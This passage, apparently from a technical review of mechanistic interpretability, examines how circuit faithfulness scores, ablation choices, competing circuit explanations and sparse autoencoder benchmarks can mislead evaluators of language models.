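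A normalised faithfulness score also subtracts what an empty circuit $\varnothing$ would achieve, with every candidate component ablated:

$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}.$$

If the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0.50, the IOI circuit scores (3.10 − 0.50)/(3.56 − 0.50) = 0.85. If the empty circuit has a logit difference of 1.56, the same circuit in the same model scores (3.10 − 1.56)/(3.56 − 1.56) = 0.77.

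This score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that a value above 1 means the circuit outscores the full model, and a negative value means it does worse than the fully ablated one. A score of 1.4 is as far from the model's behaviour as a score of 0.6, even though it looks like an excellent result.

### One circuit, many scores

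Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that a researcher makes when ablating parts of a model, including what to remove, what to replace it with and at which positions in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. They then varied the test while keeping the IOI circuit the same.

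Ablating a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it, while ablating a single connection changes the input of only one. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the recovered logit difference rose substantially, and with the circuit's own token positions the median went well over 100%. They consider this version the closest match to Wang and colleagues' claim, which was about connections. Scores were lower with resample ablation, which uses a component's activity on one other prompt, than with mean ablation, which uses an average over many. Ablating at every position in the sentence also lowered the scores, while averaging over more prompts raised them.

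The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.7/4.1, or 90%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 80% and 500%, with a mean of 290%. In the real data, some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, and Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

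Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the worst per-prompt scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero, as in the second prompt above, and do not show that the circuit's output is wildly wrong. They were more concerned about wording, because prompts built on different templates activate different circuits, on IOI as well as on other tasks. For one grammar task, the circuits for two groups of templates had almost no connections in common. The 26 heads therefore account at best for the 15 templates. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues suspect that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

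Some of the disagreement between ablations arises because they test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so its computation was known. One connection carried only information about word positions, which is identical for every input of the same length. Resampling leaves that information in place, so the connection seems dispensable. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Both results are right for what each ablation tests. On the IOI task, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only how it picks between the two names.

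A pass mark for faithfulness is meaningless unless it specifies the ablation method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) rescored the published 26 heads with the normalised formula. The circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resampling, and 0.906 with replacement values trained to keep the output close to the model's. With a pass mark of 0.85, it would fail under resampling and pass under the other two.

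### The model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit makes the same errors as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the model's other errors, the circuit gave the correct name. This low agreement on errors has little effect on the average score of 0.956 because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts.

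People often ask for an explanation because they suspect a mistake. A bank auditor who relied on a circuit like this one would learn how the lending model reaches sound decisions but almost nothing about how it reaches unsound ones.

Zhang and colleagues found missing parts of this circuit by adding back more heads at particular positions, 63 additions in all, chosen to reproduce the model's errors without disturbing its correct answers. On a fresh test set, the share of reproduced errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors. The original circuit lacked, among other things, the influence of the object in the sentence, such as a bone or a snack, which the original three-step procedure gives no reason to expect. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors,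 replacing the information about the object with that for "snack" restored the right name.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers now mostly use algorithms to find circuits, and these algorithms use a faithfulness score to choose which connections to keep. It therefore matters whether the score distinguishes better circuits from worse ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a study by much the same team, tested this directly.

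They were concerned about an effect they call context distortion. When a researcher replaces the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive altered inputs and compute something different than they do in the intact model. If one circuit works better than another with the altered inputs, it will get a higher score, whether or not it is closer to what the model normally does.

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the model. They used fourteen tasks, four from pretrained language models with published circuits and ten from InterpBench, a collection of small models built around known circuits. For each task, they made variants of the reference circuit by replacing some of its components, from just one up to 75% of them, with components from outside the circuit.

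Each circuit got two scores. The faithfulness score used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. A circuit scored higher the closer its output probabilities were to the model's on 100 validation prompts. The second score, $Q$, was the standard for judging which circuit was actually better. For most tasks, it was the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit, under resample ablation, agreed with the intact model, even when the model was wrong. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if one had the higher $Q$ and the other had the higher faithfulness.

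Misranking occurred on all fourteen tasks, even when both scores used resampling. These are the rates for pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks, by the ablation behind the faithfulness score:

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (IOI) | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than: "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" needs a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
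| Docstring: next argument name in Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym: next letter of an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, changing the replacement from resampling to zeros raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, which made the score about as good as a coin toss for choosing between circuits. The wrong choices were not near-ties, since the better-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on $Q$.

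The problem also affects circuits found by algorithms. Geng and colleagues ran each of four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits that each method returned. On the four pretrained-model tasks, with resampling throughout, the worse circuit received the better score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Switching to scores based on logit differences or probability differences gave similar error rates, and in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons the worse circuit scored better under all three formulas.

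With resampling, the wrongly preferred discovered circuits were on average only about one or two points worse on $Q$, or one or two of the 100 test prompts. Geng and colleagues counted any difference as a misranking, however small, so some of the reversals in these percentages could be noise from the choice of prompts. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to explain as noise.

To test whether context distortion was the cause, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the reversal held on both sets of prompts and the gap in $Q$ was at least half a point. They then restored some of the intact model's signals that had been replaced, without changing either circuit. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the better circuit rank higher on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections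 was enough.

A pair of circuits can be ranked only two ways, and the search had up to 50 attempts at each pair, so 96 is less surprising than it looks. The repeat on held-out prompts makes the result more convincing. But Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself. The experiment shows that the replaced signals contribute to these reversals, but it does not provide a corrected score.

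The most important limitation is that $Q$ is itself a behavioural score under resampling, so a circuit can score well on it without containing the model's actual mechanism. Using $Q$ to compare ablations also favours faithfulness scores that use resampling, because $Q$ uses it too. The InterpBench circuits, whose computation is known, all scored above 97% on $Q$, which supports its use. But the published Docstring circuit scored only 34%, and some discovered circuits scored higher. Either the published circuit is poor or $Q$ is a poor measure of it, and the data are not enough to determine which.

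### Checks against exploiting the score

An algorithm that searches for a high score may find a circuit that suits the score and little else. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, had particular reason to worry about this, having trained a reinforcement-learning agent to cut connections from GPT-2 small and rewarded it for keeping a circuit small and faithful. The faithfulness score was

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}},$$

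where KL is the divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every connection cut. Khadka then applied three further checks to the circuits that the agent found for seven behaviours outside its training.

One check was whether the agent's circuits contained the components that people had already identified by hand, which were available for six of the seven behaviours. The circuits included all of these components for four behaviours, and 11 of 12 and 7 of 8 for the other two. This is the most independent of the three checks because the agent was not rewarded for finding those components. However, it cannot be used for behaviours that nobody has studied, where an auditor would most want a tool.

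Overlap with a published circuit is also weak evidence of faithfulness. *PAHQ* (2025) cites earlier work by Hanna and colleagues in which circuits that shared 90% of their components with the human-found one had a faithfulness of only 0% or 51%, because they lacked something essential. Khadka's circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections among 156 heads and MLP layers, so they had many chances to include a named head. The published circuits also depend on the ablation their discoverers used.

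The necessity check removed the circuit from the full model and measured how the rest performed. The score $f$ fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour had collapsed. This is evidence that the model has no complete spare circuit elsewhere, since one would have kept the behaviour working. The check is less informative about whether the circuit includes superfluous connections, because a circuit with hundreds of them would pass just as easily.

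For the last check, Khadka replaced each circuit with a random one of equal size, and $f$ was 0.00 for all seven behaviours. This shows that not just any few hundred connections would work, but the test is undemanding because the model has roughly 32,000 connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size. Every circuit outperformed all of its random sets, so the test could not help anyone choose between two candidate circuits.

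Comparing the reference circuit with Geng and colleagues' edited versions of it would be a harder test. On the indirect-object identification (IOI) task, replacing a fifth of the reference circuit's connections with connections from outside it cut average agreement with the model from 99% to 66%. Replacing a single connection left agreement at 99%, so even this comparison could not show whether any particular connection belongs in the circuit.

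## When two analysts explain the same model differently

Two careful analysts can disagree about how the same kind of network works, even when the network is small enough for them to test every possible input. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement from the 120. The network receives any two and must name the result. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and they understand this one thoroughly.

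### One task, two algorithms

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the shuffle that best matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the same setup and concluded instead that the network sorts shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put object 5 in position 1.

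A neuron can check for this class, in which object 5 ends up in position 1, by adding two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the first shuffle sends object 5 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of those positions the second shuffle moves into position 1. If both positions are 2, for example, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. The sum is zero only when the two positions match, meaning the second shuffle moves object 5 into position 1. Twenty-five checks like this, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any shuffle.

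Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own coset account equally well. For example, the network's outputs correlate with a quantity from the matrix calculation, but counting shared cosets produces the same correlation. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They also ran experiments to distinguish the two accounts. A neuron in these networks normally passes on only positive sums. When the researchers let negative sums count as well, accuracy stayed at 100% and the network's remaining error shrank, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

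In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both groups had missed. The earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly, but neither explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. In the new account, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, which gives the neurons both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

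Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, which use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good explanation should give a minimum close to the true accuracy and save time. The coset account's guaranteed minimum was 0% for all 100 networks they trained. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every pair, but its minimum was 0% for roughly half. In many of those failures, they could identify how the network departed from their explanation.

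A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who relies on ablation. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, the results still seemed to support it. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have refuted it.

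*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses this dispute to argue that interpretability research needs auditing. Both original papers passed peer review, and only the third showed that each was partly correct. Lan and colleagues say the first two could not be compared because their methods differed. The networks were comparable, since all three groups used the same task and essentially the same architecture, but the groups looked for different patterns and had different standards of proof.

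### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

One dispute cannot show how often analysts would disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried to measure this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, which could include a circuit, and Mahale wanted to know whether a second analyst with the same model and software would file a compatible account.

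Mahale varied seven choices: the objective of the discovery algorithm, the type of ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement values, the evaluation metric, the rule that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from published code. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on the software library's standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the analysis plan and the thresholds for success, and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

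More than half of the combinations produced no circuit that satisfied the size rule, leaving 7,561 circuits. A fixed program converted each one into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. In the main version, the program recorded whether the circuit lay mostly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements.

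The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses lead to different statements. If $N$ analyses produce statement $c$ a total of $n_c$ times, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose four of ten analysts give one statement, three give a second and three give a third. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered ways to pick two analysts, and the two agree in 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24 of them. The flip rate is 1 − 24/90 = 0.73.

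Mahale's flip rate was almost the same, at 73.2%. The most common explanation, a distributed circuit in the early layers, appeared in 41.1% of the analyses, and the second most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, appeared in 28.5%. These two explanations contradict each other, though they describe the same model doing the same task. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

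Mahale proposes a rule for when such a statement is fit to file, called filability. If $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that give the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate, the statement is filable when

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of ten analysts would have to agree. Mahale's 41.1% is far below that threshold. Even the simplest version of the statement, with only two possible values, failed at 72.9%.

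The obvious remedy is to make everyone use the same settings. Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain if analysts shared one choice and varied the rest:

| What the analysts share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

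Standardising the metric helps more than standardising any of the other six choices, but most pairs of analysts would still disagree. The type of ablation, together with the altered prompts, affects circuit size by far the most, but agreeing on the ablation would barely reduce the flip rate.

Circuit size matters most, though it results from the other choices and is not one of the seven. The circuits had from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a statement about where a circuit mostly lies will naturally differ between a tiny circuit and one that covers much of the model. When the circuits are the same size and the statement omits size, analysts would still disagree about the layers in 27.1% of pairs. This average includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections, all of which led to the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the flip rate for the full statement ranged from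 34% to 58%.

The 73.2% chance that two analysts disagree applies only if each picks settings at random from Mahale's grid. Real analysts tend to copy the defaults of popular software, so they may agree more often, though they could all be copying a bad default. Some of the circuits are also poor candidates for filing. About a third had only ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was around 51%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names. The metrics are also unevenly represented, because the size rule removed 13 of the 3,960 comprehensiveness combinations and 3,083 of the sufficiency combinations. Just over half of the surviving analyses therefore used comprehensiveness.

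Mahale calls the program that writes the statements the choice in the paper most open to attack. Different boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed gave flip rates from 70% to 77%, so the result does not depend on those boundaries. But a company that wanted to pass could choose a program that writes vaguer statements. If every circuit led to the statement "the model uses several of its attention heads", the flip rate would be zero and the company could file the statement at any tolerance. Agreement between analysts also doesn't show that a statement is true. The rule could screen out unstable explanations, but a regulator would have to approve both the list of acceptable settings and the wording of the statements.

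The discovered circuits do carry some information. Random sets of connections had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for discovered circuits of the same size. Without matching for size, the random sets look more stable, because large random sets all lead to the same statement. The study has a single author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a language model from a different family, but has not yet run it.

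### Why the criteria allow several answers

More careful analysis may not resolve the disagreement, because the usual criteria can accept several incompatible explanations at once. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls this non-identifiability, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of values for its parameters.

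They demonstrated the problem on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logic in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then combine the results. An explanation of how the network works should identify which method it uses and where in the network it does so.

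Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched. Both algorithms fitted perfectly under intervention, with 159 different matches in total.

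The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a quite different one.

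These are toy networks, and the same counts are impossible to obtain for a language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. A bank's auditor may not care which of two circuits is correct if both correctly predict what happens when the postcode changes. The choice matters when the circuits predict different outcomes for applicants nobody has tested.

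Another weakness of starting from an algorithm is that it relies on causal abstraction, a standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher looks for a mapping between the network's internal activity and the algorithm's variables. In the indirect-object task, one variable might record whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researcher copies the activity that supposedly encodes this variable from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, then checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

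Researchers usually allow only linear translations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In practice, they rotate the activity and read off some of the resulting numbers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input, that some activity at each layer can produce any required output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps. A sufficiently flexible translation can then compute the algorithm's variable from the input and choose whatever activity makes the network give the right answer, so the match can be perfect even if the network does not compute that variable itself.

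Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by training flexible translations for Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the indirect-object task, yet the translations reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. An auditor who saw only that score would conclude that an untrained model contains an algorithm for finding indirect objects. Linear translations worked better, and in a model with 410 million parameters their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training.

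Two checks are useful here. One is to run the same analysis on a model with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. The other is to test the translation on data it was not trained on. Interchange intervention accuracy was low when the test prompts used names absent from the training data. Sutter and colleagues still see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. They suggest restricting it to linear functions when there is reason to believe that the model encodes the relevant information linearly, but an auditor would have to establish that separately.

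### Different circuits, same function?

A defender of circuits could reply that two circuits with different connections may do the same thing. To assess this, researchers first have to decide how to compare circuits, and the result depends heavily on what they count.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, so that they knew the rules behind each task. They compared circuits from an ordinary version of a model with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to that of a random baseline, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the overlap between heads fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties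 at random instead of by a fixed rule. Some other findings were stable, such as which training conditions produced larger circuits. They recommend that researchers who make a claim about a circuit state how they extracted and compared it.

High overlap can also be misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, when one discovery method selected whole components, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 62% to 100%, and those for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. Among single neurons, the overlap between tasks was at most 19%, except for one pair of closely related tasks.

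A better approach is to test what the circuits do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the best evidence that different circuits can share a function. It extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing a copying task, with words ranging from rare to common. Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. Circuits extracted again with new words of the same frequency varied almost as much, so the incomplete overlap is weak evidence that models handle rare and common words differently.

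The researchers then took the connections that the algorithm had selected for only one frequency group and added them to the core shared by all groups. These connections improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they did on their own group. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models where ablation had already shown that the rules used different components, the tests found the difference. The main limitation is that copying is a very simple task, although a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

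Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differed as much as possible. In GPT-2 they found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each solved the indirect-object task perfectly with every other connection set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They conclude that a discovered circuit is meaningful but should not be called *the* mechanism.

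It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed either one, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Either the few shared connections are important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Either way, a circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence about its role in the intact model.

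Other evidence suggests that different circuits are not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested pairs of variants of the same task and found only 43 of 136 pairs in which each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other. Mahale also tested interchangeability, by checking whether circuits got the same prompts right. The raw agreement was 60%, but this figure can be high by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated errors, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, and Mahale's circuits scored 0.015.

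Mahale takes this as proof that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, which is true of the circuits in isolation. But GPT-2 small gets over 99% of these prompts right, so most of the circuits' errors come from cutting them out of the model, and different cuts can cause different errors. The results also conflict less than they first appear to, because the copying study kept the discovery method fixed and changed only the words, while Mahale changed the method, the ablation and the metric as well. Repeated runs of one method may well find interchangeable circuits even if different methods do not.

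If one filing places a behaviour in the early layers and another places it in the late layers, the two contradict each other however well both circuits perform. Interchangeable circuits would therefore not solve the regulator's problem. A prediction about behaviour is easier to check. For example, a second analyst can test Wang and colleagues' prediction about repeated names without first agreeing on the circuit.

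## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction scores against practical usefulness

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of splitting a model's activity into features that each mean one thing. But training rewards an SAE for reconstructing that activity accurately with few features at a time, not for finding meaningful features. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether SAEs that do well on this objective also find features that are real or useful.

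### How an SAE rewrites a model's activity

An SAE takes the activity at one point in a model, a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, and processes it in two steps. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active and sets most of them to zero. A decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's direction, a learned list of numbers as long as $\mathbf{x}$, and adds up the results:

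$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ contains the feature strengths and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each token (a word or part of a word), the SAEs represented 2,304 numbers using 80 to 320 of their 73,728 features.

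The standard training objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature active at a time. Such an SAE would be a lookup table of the model's activity and wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

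### What a good reconstruction can leave out

Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activity:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2},$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens in the test data and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activity. Papers often report one minus this number, the explained variance.

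Loss recovered measures what happens when researchers put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activity. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss (its error in predicting the next token), $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss with zeros, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0. The score is (2.4 − 10.0)/(2.0 − 10.0) = 0.95. This is a high score, even though the rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability a third lower. The score is high because zeroing the activity raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction does well by comparison.

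Variance explained and loss recovered are both averages, so they can stay high when an SAE misses a rare feature. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters, and the model's activity has a total variance of 10. One direction in that activity signals that a letter mentions a certain district. Its strength is 10 in one letter in 10,000 and zero in the rest, so its variance is about 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01. An SAE that misses this direction, and makes other errors adding up to 0.99, explains 90% of the variance. If it captured the direction perfectly, it would explain 90.1%. Loss recovered would also barely change, because the error affects only one letter in 10,000. But if the model declines everyone from that district, the bank's auditor needs this feature.

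Korznikov and colleagues found a similar bias towards common features in synthetic data. They built lists of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each list, and gave each SAE the right number of features and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%, in each case the most common ones.

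This was a hard test, with 32 times as many directions as numbers, and SAEs on real models often explain more than 71%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used a different simulation, in which some features could occur only when others did. SAEs did better there. Chanin paired each SAE's features with the true ones, and for almost all the SAEs the average similarity was between 0.56 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

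### Scores based on tasks

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because better reconstruction might not make an SAE more useful. Its eight metrics include loss recovered. Another tests whether a single feature can identify a known concept, such as a profession. A third, RAVEL, tests whether swapping features can change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

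They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels from broad to narrow, reconstructed activity less well than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics. Larger SAEs generally had better reconstruction scores, but most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate as they grew. Someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction score would therefore have chosen the wrong one for many of these tasks.

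The task metrics also have problems. Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of them and recommends dropping two. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused, say, profession with gender. SCR switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work.

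In the simulation, Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal (SCR) than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, when the tests switched off 500 features, scores on both SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs came first, so that result is weaker than it seemed.

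The most reliable metric was a version of the single-concept test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Even this version had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores differed by clearly more than the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

### Automated descriptions and random networks

Researchers cannot label tens of thousands of features by hand. Instead, they give a language model texts that strongly activate a feature, and it writes a description such as "words expressing kindness". A language model then reads new texts and uses the description to predict which ones activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 activating texts and 50 random ones to test each feature's description, and the score was the share of correct predictions.

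Real text is much less balanced. Suppose the predictions are right for 95% of activating texts and 95% of the others, for a score of 0.95. If the feature is active in 100 out of 100,000 letters, an auditor who searched for it by its description would find 95 of those letters, along with 4,995 in which the feature is inactive, so about 98% of the results would be wrong.

A feature's description can also accurately describe the text that activates it without being informative about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in much the same way that Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activity, and scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model,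 with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that represented the same token with different random numbers each time it entered the model.

A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "often" even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature and found a difference that the description score does not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

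Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one baseline, they fixed all the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. This "frozen" SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 85% and 0.72–0.74 for a fully trained SAE. But in one comparison, it did as well as the trained SAE at identifying known concepts with a single feature (both scored 0.70). With so many features available, some will match a given concept by chance. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs of this test on one SAE means little unless it is at least 0.035, so the test may be too noisy to detect a small advantage from training.

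The paper's main claim, that random baselines match trained SAEs, rests mainly on a "soft-frozen" version. This version explained 79% of the variance, scored 0.88 on descriptions against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and did as well or better on RAVEL. But its directions, which started random, could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves a lot of room to learn. The fully frozen version is a fairer test of randomness, and its reconstruction and RAVEL scores both distinguish it from a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs.

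### Different seeds, different features

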